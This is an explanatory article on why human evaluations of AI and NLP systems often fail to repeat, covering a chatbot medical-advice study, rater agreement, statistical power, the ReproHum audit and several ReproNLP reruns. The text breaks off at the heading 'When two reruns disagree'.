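# The reproducibility crisis in AI evaluation: why human-rated results often fail to repeat

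## What it means for an AI evaluation to repeat

Human evaluation tests a language model by having people judge what it writes. These raters score outputs on a scale, attach labels such as "safe" or "unsafe", or pick the better of two answers. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software, have long used such judgements as the standard for checking cheaper automatic measures. In recent years, some of them have collected the same judgements a second time and often got different scores, and sometimes a different system has won. Several researchers now speak of a reproducibility crisis. The terms needed to define it are easiest to explain using an actual study.

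### From fifteen questions to a winner

*Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5.5 Instant with DeepSeek-V3 as sources of advice for patients who have tested positive for high-risk HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. The team wrote 15 questions in Chinese, based on what patients ask in ordinary clinics, and put each one to each chatbot three times, in a new conversation each time, for a total of 90 answers. Five gynaecologists, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, rated every answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, safety, agreement with guidelines, completeness and understandability. They also flagged major errors and potential harm. The team averaged the five gynaecologists' ratings of each answer, then averaged over each chatbot's 45 answers. ChatGPT scored higher on accuracy,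 4.37 to 4.12, and on the composite of all five scales, 4.32 to 4.14.

A second run could differ from this one at every step, starting with the questions. By majority vote, the experts found potential harm in 3 ChatGPT answers and 7 DeepSeek answers. All three ChatGPT answers came from one question, about whether HPV types 16 and 18 call for a close examination of the cervix. The seven DeepSeek answers came from three other questions. Another team could write fifteen equally sensible questions, include none of these four, and find no harm.

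The answers vary too, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. The total scores, out of 25, moved like this over the three rounds:

| Round of answers | ChatGPT-5.5 Instant | DeepSeek-V3 | ChatGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.39 | 21.61 | −0.22 |
| 2 | 21.79 | 19.39 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 21.57 | 21.11 | 0.46 |

If the team had stopped after one round, DeepSeek would have finished slightly ahead. About nine-tenths of ChatGPT's overall lead comes from round two. Stopping after one round would not have been unusual. In *The Quality of AI-Generated CABG Counseling*, Özbakkaloğlu, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had four surgeons compare ChatGPT with DeepSeek-R1 on 40 questions about heart bypass surgery. They collected only one answer to each question from each chatbot, which they list as a limitation. The chatbot itself may also change, because companies update online models. Hao and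 colleagues could not check whether either chatbot had changed during their two weeks of collection.

The gynaecologists also differed a good deal in how they scored the same answer. A common measure, the intraclass correlation, estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from raters' habits and noise. It was between 0.13 and 0.22 for a single gynaecologist, depending on the scale, and between 0.42 and 0.59 for the average of all five, so another five gynaecologists might well have ranked the answers differently.

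Finally, researchers have to choose the measure that decides the winner. Hao and colleagues chose theirs in advance, using the share of answers with neither a major error nor potential harm rather than the average rating. ChatGPT won on several of the rating scales, but its lead on the main measure, 42 of 45 answers to DeepSeek's 38 of 45, was not statistically significant.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, traces most variation of this kind to four sources: the wording of the prompt, randomness in the answers, disagreement among raters, and the choice of test items. The remedy depends on which source is largest, since adding test items doesn't reduce disagreement among raters.

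### Repeatable and reproducible

*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. An experiment is repeatable if someone can run it again with an identical design, which requires the outputs that raters saw, the instructions they read, and the number and kind of raters. An evaluation is reproducible if running it again produces the same results or supports the same findings. A repeatable experiment may not be reproducible, but nobody can test whether it is unless it is repeatable.

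The heart bypass study shows why the "identical design" condition has to be strict. Its surgeons rated DeepSeek the more accurate chatbot, the reverse of the HPV result. But that study used different model versions, a different medical topic and a different language (Turkish), so it does not count as a failure to reproduce the HPV study, and both results could be right.

Other researchers use the words differently. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, by Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, found that the field was far from a consensus on how to define or measure reproducibility, and that views were diverging. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), refers to "unrepeatable experimental results" that would be non-reproducible under the 2023 definitions. The 2023 definitions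 are more useful for human ratings because they distinguish a lost instruction sheet from a changed score.

"The same results" can mean the same scores, the same ranking of systems, or the same conclusion. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes reruns that reproduced some of these but not others. ReproNLP is a series of exercises in which laboratories rerun published evaluations. In one rerun, five new raters judged the readability of questions and answers written for children's stories. All three sources of questions, one of them human, scored between half a point and a full point lower than in the original on a five-point scale, but their order stayed the same. Two laboratories also separately reran a comparison of two summarising programs. One confirmed the original winner, while the other got the opposite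 order, with average ranks of 1.46 and 1.49.

A conclusion is less precisely defined than a ranking. If a rerun of the HPV study put ChatGPT ahead on accuracy by 0.02 instead of 0.25, the ranking would be the same but would no longer support the claim that ChatGPT is more accurate. The ReproNLP organisers needed something they could count, so they treat the order of each pair of systems as a finding. A swap between two nearly equal systems therefore counts as much as a swap between the best and the worst. They separately measure how much the scores change using CV*, which gives the spread of repeated scores around their mean as a percentage.

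A reproducible result can still be wrong. Measurement specialists call a procedure reliable if it gives consistent readings and valid if it measures what its users claim it measures. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. The HPV study may have this problem, because gynaecologists filled in its understandability scale, which concerns whether an ordinary patient could follow the answer. If more panels of gynaecologists gave both chatbots about 4.6, as this one did, the score would be reliable, but it would still measure what doctors believe patients understand.

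Noisy ratings usually carry some information about the model, and averaging can recover it. The textbook therefore goes too far, if taken literally, when it also says that reliability is necessary for validity and that a procedure with a different result on every run cannot measure anything about the model.

### Agreement between raters

Few researchers rerun their own evaluations. More often they report inter-rater agreement, the extent to which raters give the same item the same judgement. (An item is one thing to judge, such as a prompt with its answer.) The simplest version is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, and it can mislead badly when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

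kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Each calls 90 of them safe, and they give the same label to 90. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "safe" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would say "unsafe" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Kappa is far below the 90% raw agreement because the raters agree mostly on safe answers. Both call 85 answers safe and 5 unsafe, and they split on the other 10, so they agree on a third of the 15 answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

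Plain kappa can also mislead, because it counts a slight disagreement as a complete one. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 model responses on a five-step scale from strong rejection to strong endorsement. They chose the same step for 56% of the responses, and their kappa was 0.43, almost the same as in the worked example, where raw agreement was 90%. Yet they were no more than one step apart on 95% of the responses.

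Agreement also depends on what the raters have to compare. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, describes a test on about 4,000 prompts with three raters for each comparison. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lower when the models were evenly matched, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and higher when one model clearly won. Low agreement may come from careless raters or from answers of similar quality.

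Inter-rater agreement is not a reliable stand-in for reproducibility, because either can be high when the other is low. Belz and colleagues warned in 2023 that agreement "falls far short" of showing what a second run would give. Suppose each rater in a large population has a 60% chance of preferring system A to system B on any pair of answers. Two such raters will agree 52% of the time, which is exactly what chance predicts, so kappa is zero. A single rating is therefore weak evidence of which system raters prefer. But if a study collects 1,000 ratings from different people, the share preferring A will land within about three points of 60% in 95% of runs, and A will win practically every rerun.

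Small panels can also agree closely. In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, two experts scored three chatbots on 100 medical cases, and ChatGPT came first. The experts' ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.89 on the overall score and a kappa of 0.80 on whether the diagnosis was right. This is good evidence that they applied the same standard, but weak evidence of how another two experts would score the chatbots. Another pair might agree just as well with each other but apply a stricter standard or care about different faults. Belz and colleagues raise the possibility that, when reruns contradict each other, a competent group of raters is a statistical outlier.

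### Significance and power

Researchers usually use a significance test to decide whether a difference between two systems is real. The test yields a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the systems were equal. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

The HPV study's main measure, for example, was whether an answer was free of major error and potential harm. Hao and colleagues paired the answers by question and round. Both answers met the standard in 35 of the 45 pairs. Only one did in the other ten, and it was ChatGPT's in seven of those. If the chatbots were equally safe, each of the ten pairs would be a coin toss, and ten tosses split 7–3 or more unevenly about 34% of the time, which is the study's p-value of 0.344.

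This does not show that the chatbots are equally safe, because the test had low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. With ten split pairs, only a result of 9–1 or 10–0 gives a p-value below 0.05. If ChatGPT really is safer and would win 70% of such pairs in the long run, ten pairs would give a significant result about 15% of the time. Even that figure holds only if the pairs are independent, but the harmful answers clustered on four questions. The team did not calculate beforehand how large a sample it needed. Power rises with N, the number of items, and with K, the number of ratings per item, though increasing one may help more than increasing the other.

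The accuracy difference was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.010 after correction for testing five scales, but significance doesn't guarantee that a rerun would get the same result. If a study's p-value is exactly 0.05 and the true difference equals the observed one, a rerun of the same size has only about an even chance of reaching significance. A test also accounts only for the kinds of variation built into it. Hao and colleagues compared averages over their five experts, so the p-value bears on whether these five would find the same gap in other answers, but not on whether five other gynaecologists would find it.

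### Who speaks of a crisis

Talk of a reproducibility crisis reached AI from the wider sciences, where a 2016 survey by the journalist Monya Baker did much to spread it. That survey is poor evidence about AI. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* that 45% of the respondents were biologists and only one respondent worked in AI.

Belz and colleagues used "The Reproducibility Crisis" in the subtitle of their 2023 paper on human evaluation of language systems to describe two problems. Most published experiments lacked the information needed to run them again (they estimated that 5% were repeatable from public sources), and existing reruns often failed to reproduce the original scores and rankings. The 2025 ReproNLP overview reports the same two problems and describes the field as "still far from solving" the crisis. Belz and Thomson lead both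 papers, so the two are better counted as one source. Pandita and colleagues, a group from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, wrote in May 2026 that AI faces a reproducibility crisis "driven by unreliable evaluations". They focus on disagreement among raters and argue that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. They rely on earlier literature for the existence of the crisis and do not count failed reruns themselves.

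Researchers' own experience loosely fits both complaints. Thomson and colleagues surveyed 149 NLP and machine learning researchers in 2024. In the previous five years, 120 of them had tried to recreate some part of other people's work, and 42% of those 120 said they always or frequently got broadly the same results. That figure covers research of every kind, and people interested in evaluation may have been more likely to answer. Among those who had tried to recreate a human evaluation, over two thirds had trouble getting the full details of the original design, the most common obstacle.

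Reading a paper is enough to check whether it reports its instructions and number of raters, but showing that a result fails to repeat requires new ratings. Researchers can collect these only if the original experiment's materials survive. Existing reruns therefore come from the better-documented part of the literature, and nobody knows whether results from the rest would repeat less often.

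## Can published evaluations be rerun?

In 2022, Belz and colleagues were preparing to have more than 20 laboratories rerun human evaluations from published papers. To find experiments the laboratories could rerun, they searched two leading outlets for NLP research, the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and the journal TACL, for papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained both "human evaluation" and "participants". They found 177.

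The team dropped 61 of the 177 papers, mostly because they did not report a new human evaluation of a system's outputs. Six exceeded the team's limit of about $2,000 in payments to raters, and no more than nine relied on highly specialised raters such as doctors or followed raters over a long period. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers had enough public information for a rerun.

*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to collect details of the human evaluations in 116 papers. The team emailed each paper's authors up to three times, at least a week apart. It asked for the outputs that raters had seen, the form they had filled in, the number and type of raters, and the total cost. Authors replied about 45 papers. For 16 of these they could not send the outputs or the form, for eight they stopped answering,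 and one paper turned out to be unsuitable. For the other 20, they sent enough to continue. Authors who could not help had usually left the post, often a graduate studentship, and nobody had kept the files. Some researchers at companies could not share theirs for business reasons.

The 20 papers contained 28 experiments. The team asked further questions about 26 of them, usually over several rounds of emails, and never got all the details on its list for eight.

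### The 5% and 20% estimates

The team estimated from this work that researchers could repeat 5% of human evaluations in NLP using public information, and about 20% with the authors' help.

The team tested the lower figure on a fresh sample of 20 papers, drawn at random from 631 that met the same conditions. This time the search included EMNLP, another large NLP conference. The 20 papers reported 26 experiments, and the team used only what it could find in the papers, their supplements and linked web pages. It found both the outputs and the raters' form for one paper (5%), and one or the other for three more. This matches the first estimate but only weakly confirms it, because one paper in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. The original count of at most five papers in 116 is more informative, and suggests a rate below roughly 10%.

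The 20% figure is rounded up from 17%, the share of papers whose authors helped (20 papers). The team says only that these papers had the minimum information needed to attempt a rerun. The companion paper gives 13%, which fits the 15 papers with experiments that had no missing details. All these figures count an unanswered email as a failure. Of the 45 authors who replied, 20 (44%) could help, and some of the 71 who didn't reply may also have had their files. But for a laboratory that wants to rerun an experiment, it makes little difference whether the files are lost or the author doesn't answer.

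The audit's keyword search missed papers that call their raters only "annotators" or "judges". Adding the excluded costly and specialist studies back into the total would lower 17% only to 15% or 16%, but without them the audit provides little evidence about evaluations by doctors, such as the HPV study, or about very large ones. More than 90% of the 116 papers evaluated systems working in English, and all of them date from 2022 or earlier, so few can have involved chatbots like today's.

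### What the papers left out

The team recorded 22 properties of each experiment and counted how often it could establish each one. The table shows the results for some of these properties, for the random sample and for the 28 experiments whose authors had helped.

| Detail | Clear from public information (26 experiments) | Clear after authors helped (28 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 26 | 28 |
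| Number of items | 22 | 26 |
| Raters per item | 19 | 28 |
| Type of rater | 14 | 26 |
| Number of raters | 14 | 23 |
| Definitions of the criteria | 5 | 25 |
| Instructions | 3 | 23 |
| Practice task | 2 | 24 |
| Training session | 1 | 24 |

The difference between the columns is not due only to asking authors for information, because the columns cover different experiments and authors who answer several rounds of questions probably keep better records than most. For the experiments in the first column, readers could always find out which dataset the researchers had used, but rarely what the raters had read or done before they started.

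The gaps in the bottom row may be the least harmful, although they look the worst. None of the 28 experiments had an explicit training session, as far as the team could establish, and only one had a practice session. If a paper doesn't mention training, there probably wasn't any. Readers can't assume the same about instructions, because about three-quarters of the experiments gave raters instructions or definitions. A new laboratory that knows only that raters scored "fluency" from 1 to 5 has to write its own explanation of fluency, and its raters may then score something slightly different.

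Some details the papers did include were misleading. Several papers described their raters as experts, but when the team asked, the authors said these were graduate students or colleagues.

### Flaws in the experiments

From the 20 experiments with complete information, the team picked six to rerun, balancing small and large groups of raters, easy and difficult tasks, and untrained raters with trained or expert ones. When it went through the files, it found flaws in five of the six. Problems across the experiments it examined included reporting mistakes, script errors, and researchers intervening manually during an experiment. In some cases, the team concluded that any finding from the experiment would be unreliable, or that there were scientific or ethical reasons not to repeat it.

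These problems would affect a rerun in different ways. If a paper gives the wrong number of raters, the new laboratory will copy a design that the original study didn't use. If a script credits some ratings to the wrong system, the original result is false, and a good rerun should contradict it. If a researcher replaces an unsatisfactory rater halfway through without recording it, nobody else can repeat that decision.

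The team did not name the papers, to protect their authors' reputations, so outsiders cannot judge whether a particular flaw changed which system won. Six experiments are also too few to estimate how common flaws are. But these six came from authors who had kept their files and were willing to share them, and the team found the flaws only by examining those files. It would be optimistic to assume that experiments without surviving files had fewer flaws.

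After this discovery, the team decided to standardise the design of each experiment, correct any errors and have two laboratories run the corrected version, rather than copy the original exactly. Comparing the two new runs can show whether a method gives stable results, but is weaker evidence about the original finding. Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, proposed preventing such errors by automating as much of the process as is practical, since many mistakes came from manual steps.

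### Whether practice has improved

Repeating the audit on newer papers would give the most direct answer. Two reviews of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, provide less direct evidence.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers introducing language model benchmarks at six leading conferences, the latest from 2024. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Only 13.0% of the benchmarks used human ratings, and most scored answers by exact match, so the 16.0% figure is evidence about statistical practice in general, not about human evaluation. The review did not break that figure down by year, so it does not show whether the practice has become more common.

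The review also depended on human raters. Most papers had a single main reviewer from a team of 29. When a second person reviewed 46 of the papers, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 over 30 questions. Reviewers probably agree more easily on whether a paper contains a significance test than on whether its central concept is well defined, but the 16.0% figure still comes from raters who often disagreed.

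*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) examined far fewer benchmarks in more detail, scoring 24 of them on 46 criteria. At least two authors scored each benchmark separately and then agreed on a result. Most of the benchmarks did not report statistical significance, and most did not make their results easy to replicate. The team had favoured widely used benchmarks, including ones that developers cite when they release models, so the poor results cannot be explained by a choice of obscure ones.

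Researchers report better habits than the audit found. In the 2024 survey by Thomson and colleagues, 66% of the 149 respondents said they always or frequently release full details of the human evaluations they report, including the form and the instructions. In the audit, one paper in 20 had released both its form and its outputs, and instructions were clear for 3 experiments in 26. Practice may have improved since 2022, and the survey's self-selected respondents may be more careful than most. But respondents also seem to overstate what they do. Of the 108 who had run a human evaluation in the past five years, 60% said they usually run one when they report automatic scores. A review of ACL papers from 2022 to 2024, cited by Thomson and colleagues, found a human evaluation in only 21 of the 115 papers that evaluated anything.

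The team had asked 149 researchers the same questions in 2022. Answers to individual questions about reproducibility showed no statistically significant change between the two surveys. When the team grouped the answers by theme, it found significant increases in awareness of reproducibility and in attempts to recreate research. The increase in steps that make one's own work easier to recreate was not significant. In 2024, 97% of respondents thought that work in their field should be easy to recreate, and 9% were happy with how the field was handling reproducibility.

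Lack of demand may be part of the reason. Only 36 of the 108 respondents who had run a human evaluation had ever tried to recreate one in those five years. Of the rest, 37 cited a lack of time and 23 thought such work would be hard to publish. An author who leaves out the instructions is therefore unlikely to hear from anyone who needs them.

### Datasheets and released files

One remedy is a standard form for recording an experiment's design. Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz published one, the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), in 2022. It covers details including how many items raters judged for each system, how many raters took part, what responses they could choose from, and whether they judged each output on its own, against the system's input or against some outside reference. Two teams that have filled in the form can compare their designs line by line, and the organisers of ReproNLP,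 the series of reruns, encourage participating laboratories to do so. Belz and colleagues recommend HEDS because of the gaps they found, but they have not tested whether papers with a datasheet are easier to rerun.

A datasheet describes an experiment but does not contain its materials. Belz and colleagues argue that many more experiments would be repeatable if authors released the files they used, with a record of how they processed them and presented them to raters. Releasing the form would resolve most uncertainty about what raters saw, including the wording and order of the questions. Doing so takes little effort at the time of publication but, as the emails showed, is often impossible a few years later.

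Raw ratings matter later, when someone wants to compare a rerun with the original. One paper on rewriting text in a different style, included in the 2025 ReproNLP exercise, had shown its human ratings only as a bar chart. Belz and colleagues report that the laboratory rerunning it had to estimate the scores by counting pixels. The estimated averages were accurate to within about 0.3%, but a chart of averages cannot show how much individual raters disagreed. For some other experiments, the organisers could not compare the original and new labels for the same passages because they did not have all the original ones.

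### Evidence on checklists

Conferences have mostly relied on checklists that authors fill in when they submit a paper, such as the NLP Reproducibility Checklist, introduced in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 sets of answers from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. It compared accepted papers with 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge, Smith and others had checked by hand for an earlier study, and found that the accepted papers reported eight of ten items more often.

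Part of that increase may not be real, because the later figures are authors' own claims. At NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, 38.8% of submissions in 2019 claimed to provide code, but reviewers could confirm it for only 27.7%. The answers also hardly changed across the four NLP conferences. Magnusson and colleagues read this as stagnation after an initial gain, though the period was only about a year.

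The checklist also covered human raters only briefly. Most of its 19 items concerned computation, such as running time and model settings. In a single item, authors who had collected new data reported whether they had described how, including their instructions to annotators. For 14.1% of submissions with new data, the answer was no. Nearly one in eleven submissions with new data neither described the collection nor shared the data, and the conferences still accepted 28.9% of those, compared with 39.4% of submissions overall.

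Its successor, the Responsible NLP Checklist, has five questions about human participants, covering instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval, and demographics. The question about instructions calls for the full text, which addresses one of the worst gaps found in the audit. But none of the five covers the number of raters, the number of ratings per item, or the outputs that raters saw. An author could truthfully answer yes to all five and still leave another laboratory unable to repeat the experiment.

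Magnusson and colleagues recommended making the checklist answers public to hold authors to account. EMNLP did so in 2025, and Jinnath and Zhao collected the checklists of 3,214 accepted papers for *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026). Authors who answer no to a question that applies to them have to explain why. In the main conference, about 45% of these explanations were blank or no longer than ten words. In 281 of the 1,809 main-conference checklists (15.5%, though the paper's abstract gives 6%), authors said that a whole topic did not apply but answered yes to a question within it.

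Word counts are a rough measure, because a short explanation can be adequate, and a confusing form may have caused some of the contradictions. Jinnath and Zhao also treat the low share of yes answers about human participants as poor compliance, although many papers have no human participants. Their figures still show that many authors fill in the form carelessly even when it is public, but not whether papers marked yes for including instructions actually contain them. Checklists may have made authors report more about their computing, but there is no good evidence that they have made human evaluations easier to rerun. Belz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that authors still shared too little, despite the checklists.

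Laboratories that rerun older experiments have to fill in missing details themselves. The ReproNLP team at first tried to settle every unclear detail with the original authors, but this proved unworkable. Now the laboratories propose how to fill each gap, and the organisers approve one version for every laboratory repeating that experiment. The organisers argue that a sound evaluation should give similar results despite small differences in design. That is reasonable, but when a rerun contradicts the original, one of the filled-in details could be the cause.

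## What happened when human evaluations were rerun

Much of the evidence on whether human evaluations reproduce comes from ReproHum, the UK-funded project that audited the 116 papers. Its partner laboratories reran published experiments to learn which designs give stable results. The project's target was more than 50 coordinated reruns, according to the *ReproHum* page of CiTIUS, a Spanish partner. The laboratories reported their results through ReproNLP, which was also open to outside teams. The ReproNLP reports from 2023 to 2025 cover 34 reruns by the project's partners.

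### One experiment, two laboratories

ReproHum planned two reruns of each experiment, by different laboratories, because earlier work had shown that two reruns of the same study can give very different results. Both laboratories used the same materials and set raters' pay by the same procedure. They could not discuss the experiment with each other or write to the original authors. To save money, the later reruns covered one criterion on one dataset, such as the fluency of a set of definitions, instead of a whole study.

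*The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) describes how reruns diverged even though the organisers still wanted exact copies. In one experiment, two raters checked whether a program had correctly marked errors in translations, and the original script for computing the results had a bug. One laboratory used a corrected script from the experiment's original authors and the other fixed the script itself, but the two corrected versions gave different counts even for the original ratings. One laboratory also had trouble running the original interface and used a spreadsheet instead. The organisers left this experiment out of their comparisons.

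In another experiment, three raters each scored the first ten dialogue summaries, but the researchers kept only the scores of the "most experienced" one. Nobody could repeat that choice, because the researchers had not explained what kind of experience they meant. In a test of synthetic speech, one laboratory used 157 raters, compared with 34 in the original study.

From 2024 the organisers accepted small departures from the original, as long as both laboratories made the same ones.

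### How CV* works

Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out measures for comparing an original evaluation with its reruns. Correlations show whether the systems' scores rise and fall together, and agreement statistics such as kappa compare labels on individual items. A measure called P gives the share of system pairs that come out in the same order. For the scores themselves, Belz uses CV*, a version of the coefficient of variation adjusted for very small samples:

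CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / m

Here n is the number of runs, m the mean of their scores, and s* the standard deviation corrected for small samples. Before using the formula, the analyst shifts the scale so that its lowest possible score is zero.

The rerun of the children's story evaluation by Yao and colleagues (2022) shows how CV* is calculated. Their system scored 4.71 for readability in the original and 3.85 in the rerun, on a scale from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28. The ordinary standard deviation of the two scores is 0.608. Dividing by 0.798, the correction for two runs, gives 0.762. That is 23.2% of the mean, and multiplying by 1.125 gives a CV* of 26.14. For two runs, the ordinary standard deviation is the gap between the scores divided by √2, or about 1.41. The two corrections together multiply it by almost the same number, so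 CV* is very close to the gap as a percentage of the mean.

The new raters were stricter with all three sources of questions, which raised CV* but left every pairwise rank intact.

Another team had already rerun the same readability test. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report that this team also found the original order, with a mean CV* of 4.79 over the three sources. The later rerun's mean was 25.85. A single CV* is therefore weak evidence of how reproducible a design is, because another panel could produce a very different value.

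CV* also depends on where the scores lie on the scale, because dividing by the mean makes a given difference look larger when the scores are near the bottom. Gu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank two summaries of a document, with 1 for the better and 2 for the worse, so a good system's average falls near the bottom. Their program MemSum had an average rank of 1.38 in the original evaluation and 1.27 and 1.49 in two reruns. Subtracting 1 so that the scale starts at 0 gives 0.38, 0.27 and 0.49, and a CV* of 35.39. If raters had given the better summary a 2 and the worse a 1, the same judgements would have produced a CV* of about 21.7.

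Gu's averages also show that the two reruns differed in more than the winner. A pair's ranks add up to 3 when the rater prefers one summary, and to 2 when the rater ties them, because both then get rank 1. The systems' averages add up to 2.95 in both the original and the rerun by Junker (2025), in *ReproHum #0729-04*, which implies ties about 5% of the time. They add up to 2.60 in the rerun by Mille and Lorandi (2025), in *ReproHum #0729-04*, which implies about 40%. The instructions reserved ties for identical summaries, so either more of the summaries were identical in that rerun, for which Mille and Lorandi had to write some missing code, or the raters used ties more freely. Junker's scores were closer to the original ones, even though only Mille and Lorandi confirmed the original winner.

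The ReproNLP organisers call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They based these limits on the reruns they had seen, so "good" means good by this field's standards. Belz notes that the coefficients of variation expected in other fields depend on what researchers measure. They are below 10% for enzyme tests but 20% to 50% for tests on living cells.

### Two reruns that matched

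Hosking and Lapata (2021) compared four programs that paraphrase sentences. Raters saw two paraphrases and chose the one closer in meaning to the original sentence. A program's score could range from −100, if it lost every comparison, to +100, if it won them all. Two laboratories, in Heidelberg and Chicago, each reran the test with 120 raters.

| System | Original | Heidelberg | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
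| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Separator | −6 | −3 | 1.4 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −9 | −13.4 |
| DiPS | −39 | −46 | −45 |

The mean CV* was 4.11, and all six pairs of systems kept their order in both reruns. Arvan and Parde (2025), who ran the Chicago test reported in *ReproHum*, got this result using a different platform and a different way of recruiting raters. Their raters agreed only moderately, but there were so many judgements that individual disagreements largely averaged out.

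Part of the low CV* also comes from the scoring method. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the four scores must add up to about zero. Even raters with much higher standards than the original ones could not lower all four, whereas a stricter panel did lower all the scores in Yao's readability test.

Bai and colleagues (2021) used a similar method for summaries written in a different language from the source text. Seven raters picked the best and the worst of four summaries for each of 60 items. A system's score was the share of times its summary was picked as best minus the share of times it was picked as worst. Supryadi, Liu and Xiong (2025) reran the evaluation in *ReproHum #0067-01*. The score for the human-written summaries went from 0.26 to 0.25. Among the three programs, one went from 0.06 to 0.08, one stayed at −0.13, and one went from −0.18 to −0.19. The mean CV* was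 1.08, the lowest for any human evaluation in the ReproNLP series, and the four sets of summaries ranked in the same order both times.

Some of that closeness is probably luck. Even if all seven raters judged every item, each system would have 420 judgements, and two equally good panels could easily differ by 0.03 or more unless their members agreed very strongly. The two weakest systems were only about 0.05 apart, so their order might change in a third run.

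### Two reruns that did not

August and colleagues (2022) tested three systems that write definitions of scientific terms. Two raters, who could search online, decided whether each definition contained a factual error. In *ReproHum #0033-05*, Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025) repeated the evaluation with two new raters, who gave 300 ratings each. The table shows the percentage of definitions in which the raters found errors.

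| System | Original: both raters | Rerun: both raters | Original: at least one | Rerun: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16 | 57 | 38 | 78 |
| GeDi | 33 | 51 | 52 | 78 |
| DExperts | 67 | 54 | 86 | 78 |

When an error counted only if both raters had found it, the mean CV* was 58.71 and one of the three pairs of systems kept its order. SVM went from most accurate to least accurate. When an error counted if either rater had found it, the systems did not differ in the rerun.

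The two raters disagreed on an average of 20% of definitions in the original and 24% in the rerun, calculated as the difference between "at least one" and "both". Agreement within each pair was therefore similar, and nobody could have predicted from it that the pairs would reach such different conclusions. With only two raters, one person's idea of what counts as an error can decide the result. A check with language models supported the original ranking.

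The same paper's ratings for another criterion, fluency, were much more reproducible. Two laboratories reran them, also with two raters each, and both found the original order of the three systems. Their scores were lower, as Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) note in the subtitle of *ReproHum #0033-3*. For example, SVM's score on a four-point scale fell from 3.71 to 3.12 in one rerun and 3.02 in the other. Two raters can therefore produce a stable ranking, at least when they share a standard and apply it to every system.

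The rerun of Reif and colleagues (2022) produced the most dramatic change of winner. The original study tested ways to make sentences more positive without otherwise changing their meaning. Six raters used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how well each of 50 rewritten sentences kept the meaning, apart from the change in tone. Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with six new raters in *ReproHum #0669-08*.

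| Source of the rewritten sentence | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking only for a paraphrase | 90.3 | 45.8 |
| Unsupervised translation | 86.8 | 73.3 |
| Reif's main method | 86.5 | 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 68.2 |
| Human writers | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| Prompt without examples | 69.7 | 49.4 |

The paraphrasing prompt, the best system in the original evaluation, came last in the rerun, and the human writers moved into first place. The mean CV* was 29.86, just inside the medium range, but only 6 of the 15 pairs of sources kept their order. Five of the nine changes involve the paraphrasing prompt. The other four involve sources that were less than 1.5 points apart in the original, including two that were tied. Without the paraphrasing prompt, the result would look like an ordinary case of stricter raters and a few nearly tied sources changing places.

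Reif and colleagues used professional raters, who first practiced on ten examples and could ask questions. Onderková and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and could not hold a practice session. Agreement among their raters was very low, at 0.103 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Onderková and colleagues suspect that the lack of a practice session mattered, since it is hard to judge whether a sentence has kept its meaning when its tone is supposed to change. They also suggest that people may expect more of AI now than in 2021.

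Higher expectations could explain why scores fell in general, but not why the paraphrasing prompt lost 44 points while the human writers lost only 10. The lack of a practice session is a more plausible explanation. Without it, some raters, who saw all six versions on the same page, may have marked down the paraphrases for not sounding more positive, even though the instructions for this criterion told them to ignore that. Nobody has tested this, and a rerun with and without a practice session would be more informative than repeating the original study again.

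### When two reruns disagree

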